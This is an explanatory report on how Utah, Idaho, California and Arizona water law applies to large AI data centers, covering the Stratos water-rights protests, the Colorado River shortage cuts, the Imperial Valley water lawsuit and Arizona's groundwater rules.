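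A newcomer has little chance of getting a new water right in the valley where Bar H Ranch diverts its water. The state engineer considers new applications there only for a single household's supply, according to FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake's *Protest of Change Application a54385 (13-4148)* (2026). The developers therefore turned to the ranch's existing rights. On March 25, 2026, Bar H applied to change 1,900 acre-feet a year from irrigation to industrial use, under a right approved in 1904. Anyone in Utah can protest such a change for $15. The Salt Lake Tribune reported nearly 4,000 protests, overwhelmingly from Utah addresses.

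The protest by FRIENDS, a conservation group, used almost every ground available under the old law. It argued that some irrigation water had always drained back to the lake, so a data center that evaporated all 1,900 acre-feet would consume more than the ranch had. It called keeping water in the shrinking lake a "more beneficial use" and described the millions of birds that depend on the lake. It also objected that the developers had no tenant, financing or engineering drawings. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, had calculated that the project would have to use 97 percent less water than the most efficient gas plant he could identify.

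On the evening of May 5, the deadline for protests, an engineer working for the ranch asked to cancel the application. House Bill 60 took effect the next day. On May 7, the state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, confirmed the withdrawal, and the protests lapsed with it. The ranch's consultant said the withdrawal was "in light of" the county's May 4 approval of the project and promised a new application with more information. Deeda Seed of the Center for Biological Diversity called the withdrawal a "very cynical move" to suppress the concerns of people who had paid to protest.

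The timing did help the developers, because a new application would clearly fall under the new law, whereas Knox found it unclear whether the first one would have. But the first application gave so little detail that it could have failed under either law, which was reason enough to withdraw it.

### What House Bill 60 changed

Reports differ on when the bill became law. KSL's *New Utah law raises concerns* gives May 6, the effective date in the bill's text, although the governor had signed it six weeks earlier. The bill keeps the public-welfare test but greatly shortens the list of things that count under it, so KSL overstated the change when it said the bill does not allow engineers to consider detriment to public welfare.

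Under the Utah Legislature's *Water Rights Amendments* (2026), the engineer may judge public welfare only by a plan's effect on the beneficial use of water or on the water's "quantity, quality, or availability," plus any factor that a statute specifically directs her to consider. She may not reject a plan over a harm that another regulatory agency is better suited to address. The bill also deleted two older protections, one barring any new use that would interfere with a more beneficial use of the same water and one requiring the engineer to investigate possible harm to public recreation or the natural stream environment.

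Anyone interested can still protest, but the engineer may consider a protest only as far as it addresses a legal ground for approving or rejecting the application. Going to court is harder, because a challenger must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a "particularized injury" from the decision. A downstream irrigator who loses water would probably qualify, but a birdwatcher might not.

The sponsor, Representative David Shallenberger, wanted the engineer to concentrate on water, her area of expertise, rather than on air quality or economic analysis, according to Writing Partners. He presented the bill as part of the state's response to problems such as the Great Salt Lake's decline, according to notes from the January committee hearing in UASD's *House Natural Resources, Agriculture, and Environment Committee* (2026). Supporters said that simpler reviews would speed up transfers of water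 to the lake. This argument has some merit because a farmer who wants to send water to the lake has to go through the same review as a developer who wants to take it away.

The bill probably did not originate with Stratos. The Utah Legislature's record shows that staff had numbered it by December 22, 2025, and a legislative water commission had recommended it. News From The States reported that the state's economic development office referred Stratos in January to the authority that later approved it.

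Environmental groups disagree about how much they lost. Zachary Frankel of the Utah Rivers Council told Knox that the state had removed a tool for keeping water in the lake. Rob Dubuc, the lawyer who wrote the FRIENDS protest, said the bill did not hinder his group's ability to protect the lake. His protest largely supports that view. The bill eliminated his argument about more beneficial use and weakened the one about birds, but an applicant must still show that the plan won't impair existing rights, is physically and economically feasible, has adequate financing and is not speculative. According to Dubuc, a 2006 Utah Supreme Court decision puts the burden of persuasion on the applicant even when nobody protests.

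Frankel's concern is stronger for indirect harms from water loss, such as the toxic dust that wind can pick up from the lake's exposed bed when the lake shrinks. The engineer can consider the loss of water, but a developer could argue that the dust is a matter for air-quality regulators. According to Writing Partners, the version of the bill that the House committee heard had an exception to the other-agency rule for harm based on the volume or flow of water on sovereign land, which includes the lake bed. The enacted text has no such exception. Wilhelmsen has said that the lake can still be a factor, but no court has settled to what extent.

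The test probably doesn't cover heat from the campus, because warmer air is not in itself an effect on water. A Utah State professor warned that Stratos could raise nearby temperatures by more than 20 degrees at night, an estimate that the developers and the governor rejected as inaccurate.

The public has even less say over temporary changes. The engineer does not have to publish notice of them and must approve any that would not impair an existing right. At Project Jupiter, construction has used far more water than the finished campus is expected to use. If a Utah developer obtained construction water through temporary changes, the public-welfare test would not apply to those changes.

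### Smaller requests and a more detailed one

Another application, filed on April 28, sought just 11 acre-feet, and hundreds of protests arrived within hours of its publication, according to KSL's *Formal protests start to pour in*. Dubuc called it a "cut-and-paste" of Bar H's and expected the developers to build up their supply from many small water rights. If he was right, opponents would have had to pay for and file a separate protest against each one. The developers later withdrew this application too.

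In response to the protests, Governor Spencer Cox said on May 8 that the first phase would cover no more than 2,000 acres and use less than 1.5 gigawatts, and that the developer would never reduce the water reaching the lake. On May 29 he signed an executive order that requires state agencies to protect the lake, air quality, wildlife and electricity customers when they deal with data centers. Western States Water reported that Stratos could expand only if it met environmental and operational benchmarks in the first phase. The order can guide agencies, but it probably can't restore the grounds for rejection that House Bill 60 removed, because the bill allows additional factors only when a statute directs the engineer to consider them.

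*Critics call for more details about Stratos data center* (Knox, July 2026) reports that O'Leary also agreed to halve the project after demands from Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate. The cut does not seem to have reduced the planned power supply, since both the first water application and coverage of the current one describe a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant.

The current application dates from October 15 and again covers irrigation water from Bar H Ranch, but gives far more detail, according to Banta (2026), in *Kevin O'Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*. The project would divert about 1,712 acre-feet a year and consume about 987, including water for the power plant. A 2.5-mile pipeline would carry the rest toward the lake. Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, told KSL that 1,712 is the ranch's existing limit and that the project would consume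 less water than the land does today (*Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*).

These figures imply almost entirely dry cooling. A 7.5-gigawatt plant running all year would generate 65.7 billion kilowatt-hours, so 987 acre-feet comes to about 0.02 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly a third of the lowest company average that Han and colleagues collected, and it has to cover the power plant's water use as well. If the campus's total power is 1.2 times its computing load, cooling towers using 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing would need about 80,000 acre-feet a year. In July the developers were seeking rights to more than 13,000 acre-feet attached to the land they were buying, which would support only about 1 gigawatt of computing with cooling towers. Davies was right to call the original claim extraordinary for a conventional plant.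 The claim is less extraordinary for a plant that releases its heat through radiators, though that equipment would cost more and lose some output on hot afternoons.

Whether the lake would lose water depends on how much the ranch consumes now. The project would consume 58 percent of what it diverted. If the ranch's crops have been consuming a larger share, the lake could gain slightly, as the developers say. If they have been consuming less, or the ranch has left part of the right unused, the change would take water from the lake. Palandjian says that very little irrigation water leaves the ranch. FRIENDS argued in April that a significant part of it reaches the lake, and that satellite images showed no sign of use on the land tied to the first right. Metered diversions and crop records would do much to settle this, and the engineer can still demand them under House Bill 60. She can also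 require, as a condition of approval, that the project consume no more water than the old use did.

But an opponent without water rights has trouble raising the question of unused water. Under a provision that predates the bill, leaving part of a right unused for seven consecutive years creates a presumption that reviving that part would reduce other people's supply. The engineer may apply this presumption only if a protester names an existing right of their own that would be harmed, or if she raises the issue herself within 90 days of the application. For Stratos, that period ends in mid-January 2027.

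More than 900 formal protests had arrived by the December 1 deadline, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). That is far fewer than in the spring, but thousands of people signed these protests, so the drop is weak evidence that the new law discouraged anyone. Some of the protesters also have better standing. The Bear River Canal Company, a major holder of water rights, argued that lower inflow to the lake would affect the "quantity, quality, and availability of water" in the basin, wording that closely follows the new statute. The state's wildlife division protested that the change appeared to enlarge the water right and threatened the division's rights.

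Wilhelmsen expects to hold a hearing, and a decision can take up to 18 months. The project also needs other permits and faces three lawsuits. Palandjian told KSL in October that the project was not on hold (*Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*).

### Who controls the land

The board of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), an independent state authority that supports development with a military connection, approved the project area on April 24. The three Box Elder County commissioners consented to it on May 4. Neither vote approved the full project, according to the *FAQ on Stratos Project* from the Utah Governor's Office.

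The authority displaced the county's control, because under the *Utah Code* county ordinances on land use, health or business licenses do not apply in its project areas. But the authority could include this private land only with the county's consent. Commissioner Lee Perry said the county had little choice because the land was privately owned and had no zoning, KVNU reported. In exchange for consent, the commissioners got limits on noise and building height and a seat for a local landowner on the project's review committee.

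Perry had a point about zoning, since the county had few rules to stop a developer who built without the authority's help. But he probably understated the value of the county's consent. Without it, the developers would have lost the authority's tax incentives, which FRIENDS describes as a rebate of 80 percent of property tax and a cut in the energy tax from 6 to 0.5 percent. The county could also act quickly. It adopted a six-month moratorium on other data centers in June and banned large ones from its unincorporated land on December 2, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. The ban exempts Stratos and covers centers that need at least 10 megawatts or consume at least 10 acre-feet of water a year.

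Opponents are trying to undo the arrangement in court. In one case, residents want a referendum on the county's consent. Banta (2026) explains in *A fight over one word* that the result depends partly on whether that consent was "irrevocable" and "administrative." In another suit, announced in June, the Alliance for Better Utah argues that the state constitution does not let an unelected body hold permanent control over land use, taxes and public health (*Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA*, 2026). Utah Civic Compact has also pointed out that the authority adopted its plan ten days before the county consented, FOX 13 reported. If a court found that this sequence broke the law, the authority might be able to fix the problem by voting again, whereas a ruling against it on the constitutional claim could end its control of the site.

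The decision on the water application is therefore one of the few about Stratos that neither the authority nor the county controls. House Bill 60 makes it a narrower check than it was in April. If opponents complain to the engineer about noise or land use, she must leave the matter to whoever regulates it. At this site, that is largely the development authority, which is also O'Leary Digital's partner.

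### Idaho's ban and its exception

In House Bill 895, Idaho's lawmakers found that the water data centers require conflicts with the local public interest, is contrary to water conservation and can hurt the economy of the area it comes from. According to BillTrack50, these findings are meant to guide the director of the state's water department when a data center applies for a new water right. They match three of the grounds on which Idaho law already lets the director refuse an application. Opponents of a data center can therefore cite the legislature's findings, although the director still has to decide each case.

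The bill also bars data centers whose construction starts in July 2026 or later from consuming water for cooling unless a city, a water district or a water and sewer district supplies the water (Idaho Legislature, *Limitations on consumptive use*, 2026). Western States Water summarizes this as a choice between closed-loop cooling and public water. The bill's text is stricter, because an operator with a closed loop and a private well would also have to avoid evaporative cooling outdoors.

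The exception is large. If Idaho resembles the rest of the country, where public systems supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that data centers use on site, the ban covers about 3 percent of that water. Anderson and Stellato call the law a "uniquely Western solution" but warn that data centers' reliance on municipal water may limit its effect. The findings are not required when a city supplies a data center under its existing water rights.

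That objection is right about ordinary data centers in cities but applies less to the newest AI campuses. Stratos and Project Jupiter both turned to ranch or farm rights, and the national estimate mostly reflects older sites. Developers choose remote land for its gas pipelines and space, and a town's water system may be too far away or too small. The ban removes a real option for these developers. It also forces a developer who wants evaporative cooling to negotiate with a public supplier, which can refuse. Representative Britt Raybould, a co-sponsor, told KIVI that a supplier would have to be able to contract for the water. In Pocatello, a proposed data center was rejected locally after widespread concern about water, wastewater and infrastructure, and the developer has appealed, according to the Idaho Conservation League's *The Data Center Boom and Idaho’s Resource Future*.

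The definition of a data center leaves another gap. The Idaho Freedom Foundation quotes it as one or more buildings that house server equipment, so a gas plant next door may not count as part of the data center, especially if it has a different owner. The plant could then evaporate water drawn under a private right to generate the data center's electricity.

### Who can object, and to what

| | Utah before May 6, 2026 | Utah under House Bill 60 | Idaho, for new data centers |
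|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Anyone interested, for $15 | The same, but only people with a particularized injury can go to court | Anyone concerned in an application to the state; for city water, only through local procedures |
| Public harms that count | Almost any, including recreation and the stream environment | Effects on water, plus factors that a statute names | Effects on water, which the legislature has already found to conflict with the public interest |
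| What the applicant must show | No harm to existing rights or a more beneficial use; feasibility, financing, good faith and no detriment to public welfare | The same, without the comparison to more beneficial uses and with a narrower meaning of public welfare | The usual showings for a new right, against the legislature's findings; no evaporation for cooling unless a public system supplies the water |

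Idaho's water code already limited the "local public interest" to a project's effects on the public water resource, so Utah's new test now resembles Idaho's old one in scope. The main difference is that Idaho's legislature decided the question for a whole industry, while Utah's left each case to an engineer with fewer grounds for refusing. A Utah applicant seeking to use a ranch's water has a strong case for approval if it has good evidence that it would consume no more than the ranch did. In Idaho, the same evidence would not help a data center that wanted to evaporate a ranch's water, because the state's ban applies however little the data center uses.

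The Hansel Valley is a short drive from the Idaho border. If O'Leary Digital had chosen a site in Idaho, it would have had to cool the data center without evaporating water or find a public water supplier. The project already uses very little water, about 0.02 liters per kilowatt-hour, so Idaho's ban would probably have changed some of its cooling equipment but not kept it out of the state.

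## The Colorado River: shortage cuts and the Imperial Valley lawsuit

Utah and Idaho each decide under their own law whether a data center may evaporate a ranch's water. On the lower Colorado River, the US secretary of the interior first determines each August how much water Arizona, California and Nevada may consume the following year from Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Canal operators, irrigation districts and cities then divide each state's water. A data center usually comes last, as a city's customer.

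In August 2026, the secretary cut the three states' supply by a sixth for 2027 and 2028. By then, a developer in California's Imperial Valley had sued for river water to cool a proposed AI data center. The local irrigation district had refused the request, though it was for a tiny share of the river's water.

### Why Arizona's cities rank behind Imperial's farms

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided the river between four upstream states and three downstream ones. Congress set out the downstream states' shares in 1928, and the US Supreme Court upheld them in *Arizona v. California* in 1963. In a normal year, California may consume 4.4 million acre-feet, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 300,000, for a total of 7.5 million.

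The states' shares measure consumption, so water returned to the river does not count against them. Las Vegas sends most of its treated indoor wastewater back to Lake Mead and can take the same amount out again. A cooling tower there loses much of its water to evaporation, so it uses up far more of Nevada's share than hotel showers that take the same amount.

A state's share of the river does not determine its priority in a shortage. Most of central Arizona's river water arrives through the Central Arizona Project, a 336-mile canal to Phoenix and Tucson. When Congress authorized the canal in 1968, California's representatives supported it only on condition that California would receive its 4.4 million acre-feet first in a shortage. The canal's supply therefore ranks behind California's. It also ranks behind older uses along the river in Arizona, such as the farms around Yuma.

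The Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency in the desert of southeastern California, has one of the largest and most senior rights on the river. Settlers began irrigating the valley in 1901, and the Supreme Court's decree gives first claim to uses that predate the 1928 law. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the dams, reviews the district's water order every year. Its *Approval of Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Colorado River Water Order* puts the district's limit at 3.1 million acre-feet. Conservation agreements and transfers to San Diego and other places reduced what the district could consume in 2026 to about 2.42 million acre-feet, which is still more than all of Arizona will receive in 2027.

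### The federal cut

The rules that have governed shortages since 2007 expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states that share the river could not agree on new ones. In August, after the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held 12.5 million acre-feet. That was the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The decision, dated August 21, sets limits on the new rules, which the department will write generally every two years until 2036.

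The department issued the first set on the same day. Under the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the lower states may consume 6.25 million acre-feet a year instead of 7.5 million.

| State | Normal year (acre-feet) | 2027 and 2028, each year | Cut | Cut as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 2,040,000 | 760,000 | 27.1 |
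| California | 4,400,000 | 3,960,000 | 440,000 | 10.0 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 16.7 |
| Total | 7,500,000 | 6,250,000 | 1,250,000 | 16.7 |

Arizona was already short of water, and the 48% in ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) is the increase over its previous cut. California's position changed more because the 2026 shortage had not reduced its supply.

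California's cut of 440,000 acre-feet is a concession, because under strict priority the canal to Phoenix would lose all its water before California lost any. The figures for each state depend on an agreement that the three states had not completed when the department issued the guidelines. If they never sign one, the secretary will still cut 1.25 million acre-feet but will divide the cut under existing law. Arizona could then lose far more than 760,000 acre-feet, because its canal, which carries about 1.5 million in a normal year, ranks behind California.

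The guidelines also call for saving another 700,000 acre-feet in total over 2026, 2027 and 2028, which would stay in the reservoirs. The savings would come from voluntary agreements with the districts and cities that hold federal water contracts. If the states reach no agreement, the secretary will work with those contractors to save additional water "as possible." *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the savings as a requirement on the states, which is stricter than the guidelines' terms.

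Nevada, its Colorado River Commission and the Southern Nevada Water Authority, which supplies the Las Vegas area, sued on August 24, asking a federal court to block the framework and the guidelines. They argue that the department misapplied the laws governing the river, considered too few alternatives and assessed the environmental effects poorly. Nevada loses 50,000 acre-feet in 2027, which is only part of the dispute. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) reports that the ten-year decision could take up to 213,556 of the state's 300,000 acre-feet. Nevada says Las Vegas could lose two-thirds of its water supply, according to *Nevada sues over Colorado River plans, aiming to protect Las Vegas* (Corona, 2026).

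Such a loss would require a much deeper shortage than the current one. The department modeled shortages of up to 3 million acre-feet among the three states, more than twice the cut for 2027. But a data center built in Las Vegas now would still be running in 2036, so its owner has to consider the ten-year limit as well as the two-year figure.

No ruling in Nevada's case had been reported by early October. Mexico has its own share of the river under a 1944 treaty. On September 2, the United States and Mexico signed a deal that gives Mexico less water, according to Hager (2026), in *U.S. and Mexico sign new Colorado River sharing deal*. Mexico's reductions are separate from the 1.25 million acre-feet that the three states lose.

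### How a cut reaches a data center

Arizona is the clearest example of how a cut at Lake Mead reaches particular customers. The state's loss falls mainly on the canal because of the 1968 condition. The canal's contracts rank most farm water below the supplies of cities and tribes, so it is cut first. In 2022, the first year of an official shortage, farmers in Pinal County, between Phoenix and Tucson, lost most of their canal water while the cities lost little. With so much of the farm supply already gone, a cut of 760,000 acre-feet could also reduce deliveries to the cities.

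A city can often absorb part of its loss. Suppose a city uses 100,000 acre-feet a year, including 40,000 from the canal. If the canal delivers 20 percent less, the city loses 8,000 acre-feet, or 8 percent of its total supply. If it can pump 5,000 acre-feet that it stored underground in wetter years, it is short by 3,000. The city's shortage plan determines who gives up that water. Such plans usually begin with voluntary savings and limits on watering lawns, and restrict indoor and industrial use only in later stages.

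A data center that buys 880 acre-feet a year from this city would probably keep its water, because shutting it off would cover less than a third of the gap and the city would lose a large taxpayer. A 1-gigawatt cluster with cooling towers could need about 12,800 acre-feet, more than four times the gap, so the council would have good reason to restrict it before restricting lawn watering. The council would not face that choice if the operator's contract required a switch to dry cooling in a declared shortage.

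In this example, the data center is protected because the city ranks high among the canal's users and the data center itself uses little water. The farms in Pinal County were more exposed because they used a great deal of water under contracts that put them near the bottom of a junior supply.

Cities and districts can leave water in Lake Mead and take it out later, which can delay the effect of a cut. If the lower states agree, the guidelines will let users take up to 300,000 acre-feet of these savings a year in Arizona, 300,000 in Nevada, and 400,000 in California. Nevada could therefore cover its entire 50,000 acre-foot cut for a while. But the three states together may take no more than 800,000 acre-feet in total from 2026 through 2028. They may take none in a year that begins with the lake below 1,000 feet above sea level, so the savings are unavailable during the most severe shortages.

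In the Imperial Valley, an industrial customer can buy river water directly from the irrigation district. Almost all of the district's water goes to farms, which have a far stronger claim on the river than those in Pinal County, but a federal cut may still reach industrial customers. CEQA Developments, a law firm's blog about California's environmental review law, describes a geothermal power and lithium project that planned to use 6,500 acre-feet a year from the district. Under the county's conditions, the district would have reduced the project's supply in proportion to any federal cut to its own. On those terms, a 10 percent cut would leave a customer that buys 880 acre-feet a year with 792. A data center that also had dry coolers could save those 88 acre-feet by using them in the cooler months, and keep its evaporative cooling for hot afternoons.

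### The Imperial Valley data center

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, led by the developer and lawyer Sebastian Rucci, wants to build a 330-megawatt data center next to the city of Imperial. At about 950,000 square feet, it would be the largest in California, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026). KPBS's *The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026) reported in January that the data center would power AI development for one of the country's biggest technology companies. No AI developer has publicly committed to the site.

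The company first planned to use treated wastewater from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. It offered to buy the water, pay for upgrades to both treatment plants and send about 87 percent of the cleaned water to the Salton Sea, a large, shrinking salt lake nearby. The city of Imperial withdrew on November 26, 2025, and sued on December 4 over the project's exemption from environmental review. El Centro withdrew about a week later.

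Rucci's law firm nevertheless wrote in February that the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River," as KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* reported. Even under the wastewater plan, that would have been true only in a narrow sense, because the cities' wastewater also comes from the river, the valley's only source of fresh water.

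After trying for about four more months to rescue the plan, the company turned to the irrigation district. On April 22, 2026, it applied for 880 acre-feet a year of untreated river water for cooling. The request implies this rate of water use if the campus runs at full load all year:

880 acre-feet × 1.233 million liters = about 1.09 billion liters

330,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = about 2.89 billion kilowatt-hours

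1.09 billion liters ÷ 2.89 billion kilowatt-hours = about 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour

This assumes that computing equipment uses all 330 megawatts. If the 330 megawatts includes cooling, and total power is 1.2 times the computing load, the rate is about 0.45. Both rates are fairly close to the modeled American average of 0.36 and far below the 1.8 that Cooley and Shimabuku give for AI data centers.

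The rate is low for such a hot place. Evaporating that much water could remove only about a quarter of the campus's heat, so dry coolers or refrigeration machines would have to remove the rest. Summer afternoons in the valley regularly pass 40°C, which is too hot for dry coolers alone even in Masanet's example, so the company would probably use most of its water in summer. The company might also expect to run the campus well below full load, in which case it could use more water per kilowatt-hour.

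### The refusal and the company's case

The district refused the application on May 1, nine days after receiving it. It relied on Regulation 21, which covers small parcels and bars new connections within 300 feet of an accessible supply of drinking water. The district said the site lay within the city of Imperial's sphere of influence, the area the city expects to serve eventually, and close to places that already had treated city water. It told the company to ask the city for water, and said the city could then seek more river water from the district if needed.

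The city was already suing to stop the project, so the company calls the district's advice a dead end. On June 5, it asked the Imperial County Superior Court to overturn the refusal. Beyond Borders News' *Data Center Developer Files Lawsuit Against Imperial Irrigation District Over Water Service* describes the petition's eight claims in detail.

The company's challenge to Regulation 21 looks fairly strong. The company wants untreated water to cool its machines and argues that using drinking water would be wasteful under state law. The regulation also depends on whether a drinking water supply is reasonably available, and it is hard to call the city's supply available when the city has refused to serve the company. The district can answer that the rule concerns a site's location, which the company's dispute with the city does not change. The district's lawyer declined to discuss the case with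 KPBS.

Winning on Regulation 21 would not be enough for the company to get the water. In December 2025, the district adopted a separate policy that requires new industrial users to pay reservation and development fees, sign a water supply agreement and get approval from its board, while farmers can generally get service through its staff. The company says the district has approved water for only two industrial projects in sixteen years. It also says the district set the fees without studying the cost of service, which would violate the state constitution's limits on such charges. According to the company, some of its parcels already receive district water or remain eligible because charges for it have been paid.

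The company relies on *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District*, a 2020 appeals court decision, to argue that the district may not permanently place industry behind farming. But the decision also helps the district, because the court held that the valley's farmers have a right to water service but do not own the water, and that the district has discretion over how to distribute it fairly among all users. A judge could find that this discretion covers a data center and still rule that the district misapplied Regulation 21.

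The petition also cites articles, social media posts and remarks by district directors as evidence that the directors opposed the project before the district ruled on the application. KPBS reported that the board's chair, Karin Eugenio, had written an editorial against it. Directors are elected, and voters expect them to take positions on a project of this size. The company's complaint would be more persuasive with evidence that the district had applied Regulation 21 differently to other industrial customers.

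The reported grounds for the refusal did not include a lack of water. The data center's request is less than 0.03 percent of the district's 3.1 million acre-feet. As of November 2023, the district could in theory reserve up to 18,620 acre-feet for new non-farm projects, according to CEQA Developments. The data center would use less than 5 percent of that, and the lithium project would use about a third.

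### Would fallowing the farm replace the water?

The company has leased a 160-acre farm next to the site and has offered to fallow it, leaving it without a crop to free the water that would have irrigated it. The farm has historically received about 804 acre-feet a year, or 5 per acre. Rucci told Business Insider that the exchange would have "zero impact" on the river, according to TechRadar's *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm*.

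By the company's own numbers, the farm's water would cover 91 percent of the 880 acre-feet requested, and the district would have to find the other 76 acre-feet. This difference may also explain why KPBS reported a request for 260 million gallons a year, which is close to the farm's past supply. The full 880 acre-feet is about 287 million gallons.

The exchange could also reduce the water that reaches the Salton Sea. Runoff from farms feeds the lake, and as the lake shrinks, wind picks up polluted dust from the exposed bed. If a quarter of the farm's supply drained to the lake, fallowing the farm would remove about 200 acre-feet of inflow a year. The district's deliveries would hardly change, but much more of the water would evaporate. Opponents of Utah's Stratos project raised a similar objection about the Great Salt Lake.

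In August 2026, a California appeals court rejected the county's position that the geothermal and lithium project's effect on the lake and its dust was too speculative to study. The court reasoned that moving river water from farms to industry would inevitably reduce the runoff. In September, it ordered publication of that part of its opinion, which makes it a precedent for other projects in the valley.

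Michael Cohen of the Pacific Institute calls the data center plan "buy and dry" and warns that such deals can enrich landowners while the area loses jobs. A single 160-acre farm employs few people, so his objection is mainly to the deals that might follow. At this project's rate of water use, 10 gigawatts of data centers would need about 26,700 acre-feet a year, or the water from roughly 5,300 acres of farmland. That is less than 1 percent of the district's entitlement, but the loss of runoff and farm work would be much more noticeable than the loss from one farm.

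The company claims the right to move the water under section 1011 of California's water code, which treats water saved by fallowing as conserved and makes it available for another use. But the law protects the holder of the water right, in this case the district. The developers of Project Jupiter and Stratos turned to landowners who had their own water rights, whereas a farm in the Imperial Valley has only a right to water service. Its owner or tenant can stop irrigating, but the district decides whether the saved water goes to a neighbor's data center.

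The district sometimes chooses to send farm water elsewhere. It transfers 200,000 acre-feet a year to San Diego, more than 200 times what the company wants, and it agreed to leave a total of up to 700,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead from 2024 to 2026. These agreements weaken any claim that river water must stay on the valley's farms. But they do not show that an individual customer can arrange a transfer without the district's consent, which the company would need the court to accept.

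### The rulings so far

The water suit was still undecided in mid-October, according to *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By then the company had lost a different case that matters more in the short term. Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the county's approval of the project on September 9, according to *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026). In April, the county had let the company merge several parcels of land without a full environmental review. Anderholt ruled that the county first had to review the project as a whole.

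The company did better against the county's temporary ban on new data centers, which a court struck down because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. County supervisors had imposed the ban for 45 days in June and then extended it to June 2027. The county is now drafting a new ban, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

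The environmental review will probably reopen the water dispute even if the company wins its suit. In the lithium case, the appeals court found no adequate evidence that the district could supply that project for its planned 50 years. It also rejected the county's last-minute ideas for coping with a cut in river water, such as pumping groundwater or reducing production, because nobody had studied whether they would work. A project can pass review without a guaranteed water source, but the county has to discuss plausible alternatives and their effects. For the data center, the county would have to consider how long the farm lease lasts and how the company would handle a deeper shortage than the one planned for 2027.

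The federal government has little say over whether this data center gets water. The Bureau of Reclamation approves the district's total water order and checks that the water will go to beneficial use, but the district holds the water right and decides whom to serve. Voters in the valley elect the district's directors. In the June primary, a board candidate backed by Rucci's company lost overwhelmingly.

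The company could use less river water by relying more on dry cooling and refrigeration, but this would use more electricity on the hottest afternoons. The Imperial Irrigation District is also the local power utility, so the company would have to ask the same board for the electricity.

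## Arizona: groundwater law and Tucson's refusal of Project Blue

The Imperial Valley developer sued after a local agency refused it river water. The developer of Project Blue, near Tucson, lost its city water supply but kept the same site, changed the cooling and turned to groundwater. The campus is under construction on 290 acres southeast of the city and could have as many as ten data centers. It may never be an AI cluster, because the city expected mainly cloud computing there and Amazon Web Services, the operator named in county memos, has left the project.

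Arizona's groundwater law made this change of plan possible. The state's best-known water rule, which requires a 100-year supply for new housing, did not apply to the campus.

### Who may pump groundwater

The Groundwater Management Act of 1980 created active management areas, where state law limits and measures pumping, in the places with the worst overuse. The law firm Fennemore, in *Arizona Is Trending Towards Increased Groundwater Regulation in Rural Arizona*, explains that pumping there requires a grandfathered right for a use that already existed, a water provider's right to serve its area, or a state permit. Very small wells are exempt. A data center developer has these main options:

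| Source of water | What the developer gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City or water company | Service as a customer | The provider can refuse |
| Type 1 grandfathered right, from retired farmland | Usually 3 acre-feet a year per acre, for use on that land | The developer needs the farmland as well as the right |
| Type 2 grandfathered right, from older non-farm pumping | A fixed yearly amount for almost any use except irrigation | Rights from mining or power generation must stay in those uses |
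| General industrial use permit | New pumping for up to 50 years | The applicant must show that other supplies are unavailable or too expensive |
| Well outside a management area | Any "reasonable and beneficial use" | No fixed yearly amount |

Type 2 rights suit data centers best because the owner can generally use the water at any location (Justia, *45-471. Use of type 2 non-irrigation grandfathered right by owner*, 2024). A developer can buy one without buying the land where the pumping began.

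Under the Arizona Legislature's *45-515. General industrial use permits*, the state must issue an industrial permit if the applicant meets every condition. One condition is that any city or water company within three miles has refused to serve the site, so a city's refusal can help a developer qualify for a well.

Outside the management areas, a data center needs no such right or permit. Some rural basins have a weaker designation that stops farmers from irrigating new land, but the Arizona Legislature's *45-453. Groundwater rights and uses in areas outside active management areas* applies that limit only to irrigation.

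Arizona has begun to extend its groundwater controls. In January 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs announced a management area for the Ranegras Plain basin in western Arizona, where wells have run dry and the land is sinking, according to The Copper Courier's *Drought-stricken Arizona moves to curb groundwater use in more rural areas* (2026). Water users there will have to report their pumping and meet conservation requirements. These measures are meant to slow the groundwater decline, but officials do not expect them to reverse it.

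An earlier designation under Hobbs covered the Willcox basin in the southeast. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *2025 ADWR Annual Report* (2026) describes dry wells there and sinking land that threatens roads. SpaceX wants to build an AI campus near Willcox Playa that would be the largest data center in Arizona (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). The $50 billion proposal faces questions about water and power before a hearing on December 9 (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*). If SpaceX plans to use wells in the basin, it will probably need an existing right or a state permit. Before the designation, it could have pumped any reasonable amount.

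### Why the 100-year rule does not stop data centers

In 2023, Arizona stopped approving new housing subdivisions around Phoenix that relied on local groundwater for their 100-year supply. That decision did not by itself stop data centers. The Arizona Legislature's *45-576. Certificates of assured water supply* requires anyone offering "subdivided lands" for sale or lease in a management area to have either a state certificate showing enough water for at least 100 years or a commitment from a state-approved water provider.

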